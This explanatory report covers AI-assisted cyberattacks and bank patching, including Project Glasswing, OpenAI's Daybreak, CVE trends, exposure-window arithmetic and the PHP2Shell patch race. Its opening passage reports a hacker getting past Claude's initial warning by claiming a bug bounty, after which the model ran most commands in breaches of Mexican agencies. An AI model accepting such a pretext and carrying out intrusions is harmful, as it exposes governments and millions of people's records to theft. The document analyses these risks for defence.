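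The hacker told Claude that the work was for a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people to find and report flaws. Claude first warned the user about malicious intent but later complied, according to Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government*. SC Media's *Hacker exploits AI tools to breach 9 Mexican government agencies* reports that Claude ran about 75% of the commands sent to the agencies' computers. The hacker did some of the work by hand. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT* (2026) says that the hacker took over hundreds of internal systems and stole 195 million records, more than one for every person in Mexico.

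The hacker broke into nine organisations in about seven weeks, which would probably have taken a team without AI. The hacker used AI products already on general sale, months before the first model finished AISI's simulated company network.

Ordinary security measures, such as patching and dividing networks, would probably have prevented much of the damage. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* describes outdated security practices as a significant factor in the hacker's success.

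Gambit had a commercial reason to publicise the case, since it announced $61 million in funding alongside its first findings. But Anthropic investigated the claims and banned the accounts involved, which makes the main points more credible. The case may also partly involve finance, since an early account in ThaiCERT's *Hackers Used Claude Code to Develop Attack Tools* (2026) reported at least ten victims, including one financial institution.

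### How break-ins usually begin

Individual cases are weak evidence of which routes attackers use most. Verizon, a US telecoms company, publishes an annual study of data breaches across all industries. In the 2026 edition, 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20% a year earlier, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Stolen credentials, such as passwords, accounted for 13%, TechRadar's *Forget stolen passwords* reports. They had been the most common starting point in every previous edition.

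The change came too early for Mythos Preview to have caused it. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that the data cover November 2024 to October 2025. According to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*, Verizon's researchers attribute the change more to companies' growing difficulty in keeping up with patches than to AI, but they expect new models to make the problem worse.

The 13% also understates the importance of credentials, because it covers only the first step of each breach. Attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of the breaches, according to Passwork, which sells password-management software.

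The thefts in India and at Binance show why both routes matter to financial firms. In India, attackers got in through unpatched software, and a model that is good at exploiting flaws would help with such an attack. The Binance hackers got in by deceiving employees and then used stolen credentials, so faster patching would have done little to stop them.

### Predictions about banks

Experts quoted in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) attribute an increase in attacks to new models. They may be right, but Verizon's figures end in October 2025 and Anthropic's in March 2026, so neither can confirm it. The evidence since then is mainly individual cases and official warnings, such as those from India.

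Roberts predicts that the methods used against Binance will reach banks. Roberts argues that crypto companies are "typically excellent at security", so hackers who can rob the largest of them can probably also rob some banks and credit unions. But crypto exchanges are unusually attractive targets. They keep some of their assets in wallets that software can empty within minutes, and nobody can simply cancel a completed transfer. Banks can sometimes block or recover a payment, which makes a theft of several billion dollars harder to complete. But they have to act quickly, and the thieves in India moved the money out of the mule accounts before many banks could have reacted.

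## What have defenders found and fixed with the same models?

Defenders using frontier models have found far more flaws than they have fixed, although some have fixed many. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the work, fix flaws more slowly. By November, Anthropic knew of patches for about one in eight of the flaws it had reported to such projects.

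### Project Glasswing

Anthropic named 11 launch partners on 7 April. JPMorgan Chase was the only bank. The others were Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network equipment maker Cisco, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme and gave another $4 million to open-source security groups.

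Partners can use the model on their own code and on the open-source code they depend on. They can also have it test finished programs without the source code, or have it try to break into their own systems.

Carlini and colleagues describe how Anthropic's team searches a program for flaws. The model first rates every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one. A file that checks passwords or reads data from the internet scores high. Separate copies of the model then take one file each, starting with the highest-rated. Each copy reads the code, looks for possible flaws and runs the program to test them. If it finds a flaw, another copy checks whether it is real and serious enough to be worth a person's time.

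People do most of the work after that. If a partner owns the code, its engineers can write and release the patch, but if the flaw is in somebody else's code, the partner has to report it and wait for a fix.

Anthropic's search found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls. An attacker could have crashed any OpenBSD machine remotely by connecting to it. The run that found the flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of the whole search is a fairer figure. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. At that rate, $100 million would pay for at least 5,000 searches of the same size.

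The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Its age shows that it was hard to find, but Carlini and colleagues do not rate it as critical and think it would be hard to exploit.

On 22 May, Anthropic announced that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

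Anthropic did not say how many of their 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, but it did give some signs of faster repair. Palo Alto Networks' latest release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

### Firefox

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes one partner's work in much more detail. Mozilla had tried using older models such as GPT-4 to review code, but they raised too many false alarms to be practical. Results improved when Mozilla gave newer models a harness in which they could write and run tests to discard wrong guesses. Mozilla now runs many copies at once, each looking at a different file. Its staff remove duplicate findings, rank the rest and pass them to engineers. Over 100 people contributed code to the repairs.

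Mozilla fixed 423 flaws in April, and Mythos Preview found roughly 300 of them. Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Outsiders reported another 41. Mozilla found the remaining 111 itself, about a third of them with Mythos Preview, a third with other models and a third with older methods.

Aldasoro and colleagues describe the April total as a sixfold jump after the announcement of Mythos Preview. They are evidently comparing it with February and March, when Mozilla was already using Claude Opus 4.6 and fixing 60 to 70 flaws a month. The April total is at least 14 times the monthly totals of 2025, so part of the increase since then came before Mythos Preview.

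Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, which means that ordinary browsing, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. But an attacker usually needs several flaws to take over a computer through Firefox, because the browser confines each website to a sandbox. Mozilla also assumes that an attacker could exploit each flaw and fixes it without checking. This is sensible for a defender, but it makes the count a poor measure of how many usable attacks the fixes prevented.

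Some of the best evidence for defenders comes from the model's failures. Mozilla's logs show many attempts to escape the browser's sandbox by a route that researchers had used before. All of them failed because Mozilla had since changed the browser's design to block it. Such a change also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote in April that "Defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively", according to TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026). The hope is that defenders who can search for flaws cheaply will fix those that have built up over decades, leaving attackers little to find. Aldasoro and colleagues consider it an open question whether the number of fixes will fall again as this backlog shrinks.

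It had not obviously happened by November. The Firefox team was spending 27% of its engineering effort on security fixes, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. Google had fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, was still optimistic that engineers could fix flaws before attackers used them. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, warned that the volume of flaws could lead to more outages if companies handled it badly.

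### OpenAI's Daybreak

In early November, OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-6 Cyber, had found 81 more flaws in Firefox. OpenAI gave Mozilla suggested fixes along with the reports, and Mozilla began sending out updates, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Firefox therefore still had flaws after months of searching with Mythos Preview and other models. The new model may have found old flaws that the others missed, or flaws that engineers had added since.

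GPT-6 Cyber is part of Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. OpenAI announced Daybreak in May 2026, a month after Glasswing, and expanded it in June, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Patch Security Flaws* (2026). Approved defenders get models OpenAI has adapted for security work and Codex Security, a tool that looks for flaws and helps patch them. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access, ten times the value of Glasswing's credits. Both companies are giving away their own product, so the programmes probably cost them less than these figures suggest.

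In its June expansion, OpenAI put more emphasis on fixing vulnerabilities. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone," the company said in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program*. It signed up security and consulting firms, including CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture, to bring its models to more organisations.

GPT-6 Cyber is also clearly useful to both defenders and attackers. EconoTimes reports that it reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and built 948 working exploits that give a user more control of a machine than they should have. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits a security researcher sets, which matters a good deal if it can build such exploits.

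### The open-source backlog

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws they had found did not yet have a patch. They had been searching for only about a month, so this was unsurprising, and later counts are more informative. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserves some of the figures that Anthropic published on 22 May. The latest figures come from Anthropic's public dashboard.

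| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 0.4% | 1.7% |

On the broadest measure, more than 98% of the possible flaws still had no known patch in November. This overstates the backlog, because the top row includes every crash and suspected flaw the models produced, before anyone checked them. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these findings by November and confirmed 94%, but some of the confirmed flaws were already known, and maintainers would not consider others worth fixing.

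Checking and reporting are slow too. The firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but only 1,862 of the flaws they reviewed had gone to maintainers. Anthropic sent maintainers another 3,225 without this outside check, and some may be false alarms.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches: most maintainers were still within the usual 90 days, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many had more reports than they could handle. The first reason no longer explains much, because the 90-day period for everything reported by 22 May ended in August. Even if all 629 known patches fixed flaws from that group, around 60% of the group would still lack a known patch. The share may be somewhat lower, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals.

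Companies that repair their own code have moved much faster. In May, Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes. Within three weeks, users had patched more than 2,100 flaws with the tool and Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Anthropic says the faster pace is largely because these companies did not have to report flaws to volunteers and wait. Banks that write much of their own software could benefit too.

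### What the CVE counts add

The flaws that defenders find should also appear in public records. Aldasoro and colleagues count almost 20 new critical CVEs a day after 1 April 2026, roughly double the earlier rate. The timing fits the arrival of Mythos Preview, but there are several reasons for caution.

The new figure covers only seven weeks, and Anthropic's search of open-source code can directly account for little of it. About ten extra critical CVEs a day over seven weeks adds up to well over 400, but by 22 May only 88 of the patched flaws Anthropic had reported had a CVE or similar public notice, and some of those were less serious. Glasswing partners, users of other models and ordinary researchers must have found most of the rest.

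Aldasoro and colleagues suggest that an earlier rise in CVEs, after 2021, may be related to the first AI coding assistants. If these tools helped people write more software, some of the extra CVEs may reflect new flaws rather than better searching.

CVE counts also depend on how companies keep their records. In Firefox 150, Mozilla grouped 316 flaws under three CVE numbers. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla has since started to publish a separate notice for each flaw of this kind, so its count could rise sharply even if it found no more flaws than before. They add that software makers don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves.

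Epoch AI looked at a narrower group of 21 well-known organisations. Their number of high and critical CVEs was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. This is better evidence of an effect, but the organisations were also spending far more on searching for flaws, partly with credits from Anthropic. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money.

### Does Anthropic gain from alarm?

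Anthropic sells access to the model whose dangers it publicises, as well as a tool for finding flaws. Crisanto and colleagues mention accusations that the company deliberately amplified fear to draw attention to its products. According to a count they cite, Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026 and OpenAI used it 30 times. The count is weak evidence of a motive, since a company that publishes a lot about security will use the word often.

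Security expert Bruce Schneier raises more substantial objections in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026). He calls the programme a "fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic asks the public to trust figures whose details it won't release. He accepts that the model is finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but denies that it is better at this than other models.

Companies other than Anthropic have also provided evidence that the flaws are real. Mozilla published a sample of its bug reports and released fixes. It had free access to the model, but it has little to gain from exaggerating the number of flaws in its own browser. Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Its claim is less persuasive because it sells security products.

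Schneier's doubts about whether Mythos Preview is special have more support. Epoch AI points to AISLE, a start-up which claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased. It also cites curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data over the internet. Mythos Preview produced five findings in curl, but only one was a real vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model was better than the AI tools the project had already used. Epoch AI concludes that the model's main advantages in finding flaws are probably fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws matter. Both save defenders' limited time.

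Even that judgement seems uneven. In April, contractors working for Anthropic gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical, and agreed with that rating for only 62%. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with the software maintainers' ratings. Among flaws rated by both, the model rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic did not say who rated the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing's partners counted as serious. If the partners relied on the model's own ratings, that total may be a considerable overestimate.

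Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, also found that about five months into the programme, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, but its detailed ledger marked only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company lowered three of its totals in November after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates.

Outsiders will be able to check more of this over time. For each flaw in the ledger, Anthropic publishes a hash, a digital fingerprint of the details. When it later releases the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hash. Anthropic therefore can't rewrite a finding unnoticed, although the hash can't show that the finding was important.

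### Banks' own systems

JPMorgan has had access to Mythos Preview since the launch. In June, Anthropic expanded Glasswing to around 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. According to Crisanto and colleagues, the new members included the New York Stock Exchange and Swift, whose network carries payment instructions between banks. Governments and companies still disagree about who else should have access.

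Anthropic's May update combines the results of all its partners, so it does not show how many flaws JPMorgan found in its own systems. Public records probably also miss most of what banks find. Software makers publish flaws so that their customers know to install the patch, but a bank that finds a flaw in code only it uses has nobody outside to warn, and publishing it could help attackers.

In the update's only banking result, Mythos Preview helped a partner bank detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million wire transfer. An attacker had broken into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to support the transfer request. Anthropic doesn't name the bank or explain what the model noticed, so it is hard to know whether the bank's usual checks would have caught the fraud anyway. Still, the case suggests that frontier models can help against attacks that no patch would prevent because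 they depend on deceiving people, as the Binance theft did.

OpenAI also promotes Daybreak for investigating threats, detecting intruders and responding to attacks. There is less evidence on how well models do these tasks. Of the 15 or so tests in Epoch AI's cyber index, only one, from Microsoft, is specifically about defence. In that test, a model reads reports about attackers' methods and writes rules to detect the same behaviour in a company's logs. A bank's logs are full of unusual but innocent activity, so a useful rule also has to avoid raising too many false alarms.

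Checking code before release may be more valuable. Mozilla planned to have its system scan each change to Firefox as engineers make it. A flaw caught then never reaches users, so nobody has to report it, publish a notice or install a patch. A bank can do the same with the code it writes, though not with most of the code it gets from others.

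## Can banks install fixes before attackers use the flaws?

Often they cannot. A large bank may need days or weeks to install a patch, while attackers with a good AI model may need less than a day to turn the same patch into an exploit. Attackers used to be slower, so a bank that installed a patch within two weeks could usually expect to be in time.

### How a patch helps attackers

Releasing a patch starts a race, because attackers can use it to find the flaw it fixes. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), an EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole, warns in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) that attackers can reverse-engineer any patch. It says models then need "significantly less than a day" to turn the flaw into a usable attack. This creates what the ESRB calls "unpatchable time windows", when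 a firm cannot test and install a patch as fast as an attacker can exploit the flaw.

Frank Elderson sits on the Executive Board of the European Central Bank (ECB) and helps lead its supervision of banks. He told the Financial Times in May 2026 that attackers could reverse-engineer fixes within 30 minutes, according to CryptoNewz's *‘Clock Is Ticking,’ ECB Warns Banks Over Mythos and AI Cyber Risks*. He concluded that banks can no longer leave even minor flaws for a later round of updates, according to The Next Web's *The ECB is convening banks to fix the cybersecurity flaws*.

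Both figures are officials' summaries, not measurements. They roughly match Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview needs hours to exploit a flaw, but they can't hold for every flaw. In ExploitGym, the same model failed to exploit most of the flaws within two hours, although it was not given the patches, and newer models are better. Still, half an hour is probably enough time to exploit an easy flaw but not a typical one.

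### What a bank does before it installs a patch

Suppose a bank uses a web server program to receive payment instructions, and the program's maker publishes a critical patch. The bank's staff first have to assess the flaw by finding out which machines run the program, which version each has, and whether an outsider can reach them. The ESRB points out that banks make a separate risk assessment for each flaw and each affected system, which works well for a few critical flaws a month but not for a very large number.

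Next, the bank installs the patch on a copy of the system and checks that everything still works. Payments must arrive exactly once, fraud checks must run, and the day's totals must match those in the bank's other systems. A patch that changes how two programs exchange data can cause an error that nobody notices until the accounts fail to balance.

Someone other than the person who prepared the change then has to approve it, which guards against mistakes and dishonest employees. Regulators require banks to follow structured procedures for testing and approving changes, and the ESRB acknowledges that these rules can slow urgent repairs.

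Installing the patch may mean restarting the system, so the bank needs a time when customers can do without it. Many banks make such changes at night or at weekends, and avoid them around the end of the quarter or year. The Institute of International Finance, a trade group for banks, wants them to patch at other times too. It argues, according to Crisanto and colleagues, that people should see planned downtime as a sign of responsible security rather than a failure.

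This assumes that the bank has a patch to install. If the flaw is in a library inside a commercial product, the bank has to wait for the product's maker to release a patch, and the maker may be slower than the attackers to adopt AI. If a cloud company runs the system, the bank may only be able to ask when the flaw will be fixed.

Old systems make every step slower. A bank may have poor records of what a 30-year-old program does, and the people who wrote it may have retired, so assessment takes longer. Without a realistic copy of the system or automatic tests, staff must check the patch by hand. Managers hesitate to approve a change whose effects nobody can predict. An old service may run on a single machine that has to stop while the patch is installed, whereas a modern one often runs on several machines that the bank can restart one at a time. The old system's supplier may also have stopped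 making patches or gone out of business. The ESRB says such systems were often designed without security in mind, which makes them hard to improve even when there is time.

AI models can help trace where a bank uses a program and write the missing tests. They can do much less about a supplier's delay or a system that the bank cannot take offline until Saturday night.

### The exposure window in numbers

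The figures in this part are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Count both times from the day the patch comes out:

exposure window = days until the bank installs the patch − days until attackers have an exploit

If the answer is negative, the window is zero, because the bank finished first.

| Bank installs the patch | Attackers have an exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| after 14 days | after 21 days | 0 days |
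| after 14 days | after 1 day | 13 days |
| after 7 days | after 21 days | 0 days |
| after 7 days | after 1 day | 6 days |
| after 14 days | 4 days before the patch | 18 days |

The bank in the first two rows takes 14 days to install a fix in both cases, but it goes from being safe to being exposed for 13 days because attackers need only one day to produce an exploit instead of three weeks. Halving the installation time to seven days would remove seven days of exposure in the second case but make no difference in the first, where the bank was already safe.

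The difference between Elderson's 30 minutes and the ESRB's "less than a day" hardly matters to this bank. Even if attackers had an exploit the moment the patch came out, the bank would be exposed for only 14 days instead of 13. Almost all the remaining exposure comes from delays by the bank and its suppliers.

The last row covers flaws that attackers discover before a patch exists. Even a bank that installs every patch immediately is exposed to these flaws until the patches are released.

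Delays grow when patches arrive faster than a bank can install them. Suppose that 40 critical patches arrive each week and the bank can install 30. The backlog grows by 10 a week and reaches 130 after 13 weeks. Clearing it would take more than four weeks, so if the bank handles patches in order of arrival, a new one waits about 30 days before anyone starts on it. If the work still takes 14 days, installation now takes 44 days, and an exploit that appears one day after the patch arrives leaves the bank exposed for 43.

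Raising capacity to 40 patches a week would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it. At 50 a week, the bank would need another 13 weeks to catch up.

Banks install the most urgent patches first. If only 25 of the 40 patches that arrive each week are urgent, this bank can keep up with those, but the others wait, perhaps indefinitely. The ESRB objects that an attacker can combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, and Elderson makes the same point in *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026), a speech to a banking conference. If models are good at finding such combinations, scoring the severity of each flaw separately is a less reliable way to decide which patches can wait.

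The exposure window measures how long attackers have to use a flaw, not how likely they are to break in. An attacker still has to choose the bank, reach the flawed machine and have an AI model that will help. But attackers can scan the whole internet for vulnerable machines, so a bank that is exposed for six weeks should not count on being overlooked.

### Speed against stability

A bad update can stop a bank as effectively as an attack, so skipping some of the steps to install fixes faster is risky. In July 2024, CrowdStrike, a US security company, sent its customers a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world, at banks and many other firms. The ESRB says people regard it as the largest operational incident in history and cites estimates that it cost the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, more than $5 billion.

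CrowdStrike's update was unusual because it reached so many firms at once and computers installed it automatically. A patch that one bank installs too hastily would normally disrupt only that bank. However, small risks add up when patches are frequent. Suppose, for illustration, that one untested patch in 100 causes an outage. A bank that installs 30 a week has a 26% chance each week of at least one outage (1 − 0.99³⁰). If testing reduces the risk to one patch in 1,000, the weekly chance falls to 3%.

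The ESRB describes several trade-offs. A bank can patch quickly and risk outages, or test thoroughly and remain open to known attacks while it tests. It can concentrate on the most dangerous flaws and knowingly leave the others, or replace its present method with a new one that may prove too slow. The right choice depends on the system, and the ESRB does not recommend one for every bank.

A few minutes of downtime on a public web server probably does less harm than leaving it exposed to a known exploit for another day. But a faulty patch to the ledger that records every customer's balance could do more damage than most intruders, and outsiders should not be able to reach the ledger directly anyway. Banks can also reduce the conflict between patching quickly and avoiding outages by patching a few machines first and watching them for an hour or a day before patching the rest. If CrowdStrike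 had released its update this way, far fewer computers would have crashed.

### How well firms keep up

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, so firms have a strong reason to fix them. Yet organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to Verizon figures that Crisanto and colleagues cite.

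A flaw doesn't count as fully fixed if a firm has left even a few servers unpatched, so the figure doesn't mean that firms ignored the other 74%. The figures also cover all industries, and banks may do better than average. But firms were already falling behind before Mythos Preview added to the number of newly discovered flaws.

Evidence on banks themselves comes mainly from supervisors. *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ECB's 2026 review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor supervisory scores. The review covered 108 banks (Banca d'Italia, *Meccanismo di Vigilanza Unico*, 2026), so 92% is about 99 of them. The percentage is not an estimate of how many banks an attacker could break into, because a deficiency can be anything from an incomplete record to a serious security flaw and need not concern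 patching. Still, with deficiencies this common, it is hard to argue that only a few badly run banks need to improve.

A year earlier, ECB Banking Supervision (2025) had already told banks to do more to fix known weaknesses in their cyber defences and their arrangements with suppliers.

Elderson gave a more favourable picture in a speech in June. In 2024, the ECB tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a severe cyberattack, and by mid-2026 they had dealt with almost three-quarters of its findings. He called finance one of the best-prepared sectors and said that no cyber incident had yet threatened the survival of a major bank, but that some banks' preparedness was still weak. This is compatible with the 92%, since a bank can be better prepared than most companies and still have faults. However, taking two years to fix almost three-quarters of known gaps is slow if attackers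 need only hours.

Banks that use AI to look for flaws have more to fix. In May 2026, large US banks with early access to Mythos Preview were rushing to fix scores of weaknesses it had found, according to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *ECB Urges Banks to Quickly Prepare for AI-Assisted Cyberattacks* (2026). These banks at least learned of the weaknesses before an attacker did.

### The PHP race of October 2026

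PHP, a programming language, powers about 70% of websites. A bank may use it for a public web page or depend on a supplier that does. In October 2026, the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, nicknamed PHP2Shell, started a worldwide race to patch them. The more serious flaw let an outsider run commands on a vulnerable web server without logging in.

Whittaker (2026) writes in *PHP had a rough week for security* that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024, but the maintainers did not fix them because nobody could exploit them. Earlier in 2026, a team at the security firm Calif built working exploits for the bugs, which were more than a decade old, with some help from AI. The maintainers' decision may have been reasonable in 2024, but it depended on how hard the bugs were to exploit, and that changed. Banks have made many similar decisions about the minor flaws in their own backlogs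 and may need to revisit them.

Calif reported its findings to the PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, and the two spent months preparing a coordinated release. The largest web hosting companies received the fixes early so they could protect many sites before attackers could study the public patch for clues.

The flaws stayed secret until the last few days before the release. On 20 October, an anonymous post and screenshots of an exploit tool began to circulate, and the security firm watchTowr publicly confirmed the flaws. Daubois (2026) writes in *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* that PHP brought its release forward by a day, to 21 October. He says the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details people needed to protect themselves. For about a day, many firms therefore knew about the flaws but had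 no patch and were getting bad advice.

Some attackers had started before the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). Whittaker infers that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Other security companies also saw attempts before the release (Arghire, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, 2026). If those attackers had a working exploit, a firm that patched on 21 October was exposed for four days, and one that took two weeks was exposed for 18 days.

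Early attacks also put pressure on the companies keeping the flaw secret. Chainguard, a software supplier, shipped the fixes to its customers before the agreed date. Its chief executive, Dan Lorenc, said that reports of exploitation justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, disputes those reports and calls the decision wrong. Chainguard's customers gained time, but each early release gives attackers another chance to study the fix while everyone else waits for it.

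InfoQ reports that when the patches came out, operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed version and how to tell that it was installed. Many firms were therefore still assessing the problem when attackers began "mass activity", which *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates to shortly after the release. Many servers also ran outdated versions of PHP. The project released fixes for four recent versions, so a firm with an older one generally had to upgrade first, which can break programs that depend on the old version.

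Despite the mass activity, nobody had reported mass exploitation by 26 October, although attackers had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, according to SC Media UK. Four days later, Whittaker still saw no initial wave of hacks and credited the early fixes for large hosts. Whittaker also thought the world had been lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit, and warned that millions of websites and servers remained unpatched. By 4 November, the headline of Ferreira (2026), in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, described the exploit as one that "ravages servers". The earlier reports may therefore not reflect what happened after the first days.

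The PHP case shows that giving fixes to a few large companies first can protect a great many users. Banks could benefit from a similar arrangement for the software they share, but giving hundreds of banks early access would make a leak more likely. The case is not a clean test of how quickly attackers can work backwards from a patch, because some attackers had a head start and others could use leaked material.

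### How to protect a system that is still unpatched

If a bank can't install a patch in time, it can make the flaw harder to reach. It may be able to switch off the affected feature, disconnect the machine from the internet, or use a filter to block suspicious requests before they reach the machine. These measures are often quicker than patching because they leave the program unchanged. But a filter only stops the forms of attack its designers thought of, and a bank can't disconnect its main website for long.

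Separating networks limits what an intruder can do after breaking in. Suppose a bank's web server has an unpatched flaw but can connect to only one other machine, to which it sends payment requests in a fixed format. An attacker who takes over the server still can't browse the bank's files or log in to the system that releases payments. If the server shares an open network with everything else, one missing patch may expose the whole bank. But the bank has to separate its networks before an attack, and the firewalls that enforce the separation are software with flaws of their own.

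Strong authentication also helps defend against the later steps of an attack. A bank can require a physical security key as well as a password, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in. It can also check every request between its systems, even those from inside the network, which is an approach called zero trust. Neither control would have stopped an attacker from exploiting the PHP flaw, which needed no login, but both make it harder to use a compromised web server to gain an employee's access. Crisanto and colleagues report that financial authorities still regard such controls, along with good patch management, as the foundation of cyber security.

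The bank also has to notice the intruder quickly. In 2025, criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another, 65% faster than a year earlier, according to CrowdStrike figures quoted by Crisanto and colleagues. An analyst who reads the alarm the next morning will be too late, so banks increasingly need software that can automatically cut off a suspicious machine. The ESRB notes that speed again conflicts with stability, because an automatic response gives attackers less time inside but a false alarm could shut down a healthy payment system.

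## How could cyberattacks on banks become a financial crisis?

A cyberattack could become a financial crisis if it stopped many banks at once, or a service that other firms cannot do without. The stoppage would also have to last long enough for depositors and lenders to withdraw their money from firms that were not attacked. No attack on banks has done this so far. In November 2026, the ECB said that no cyber incident had yet become systemic in euro area banking, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Warns Cyber Incidents at Tech Providers Could Hit Euro Area Banks* (2026).

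### Why most incidents stay local

Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to report major computer failures. They reported 3,383 that year, about one for every five or six firms, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU authorities warn of rising cross border ICT risks in finance* (2026). Around a third affected more than one country, but the direct impact on customers and transactions was generally limited.

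Only 10% of these failures, or nearly one a day, were cyber incidents, according to Sikder's *EU's First DORA Review Finds One-Third of Financial ICT Incidents Spread* (2026). Among banks, 38% of major incidents were related to changes to their own IT, according to Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026).

Regulators see the low share of cyber incidents as a sign that firms' defences work, according to Solutions Magazine's *Of the 3,383 incidents recorded in 2025, cybersecurity accounted for only 10%*. They may be right, but the share also depends on what attackers had the resources to try. The ESRB points out that financial stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding or overlapping. It also relies on advanced, coordinated attacks being expensive and rarely aimed at the whole system. If one bank is down for a day, its customers can use another card and its trading partners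 can wait, but these workarounds are less effective if several large banks are down at once.

AI most directly changes the cost of attacks. The 2025 figures predate Mythos Preview, but in ECB data up to September 2026, malicious acts were still a small share of major incidents.

The ESRB distinguishes systematic cyber risk, where attackers hit many firms independently, from systemic cyber risk, where the attacks together impair the financial system. If ten gangs rob ten banks in a month and each bank absorbs its loss, the risk is systematic. It becomes systemic if the losses add up to more than the banks can absorb, or if an attack halts one bank and leaves others unable to pay.

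### One flaw in software that many banks share

Suppose each of ten large banks has a 1% chance of a serious outage in any week. If the causes are unrelated, the chance that five or more banks have outages in the same week is about one in 40 million. Now suppose every outage comes from one component that all ten banks use. The average number of outages is the same, but all ten banks go down together about once every two years.

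Real banks fall between these extremes. They run different versions of the same software, and outsiders can reach it at some banks but not at others. An attacker also has to complete a separate attack chain at each bank, which used to require a large team. AI agents could run many of these attacks at once.

A shared flaw doesn't have to cause a financial crisis. The race to patch PHP in October 2026, for example, did not lead to one. PHP runs websites, which are usually well separated from a bank's ledger. A flaw in the software that banks use to log staff in or connect internal systems would be more dangerous.

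### A provider that many banks depend on

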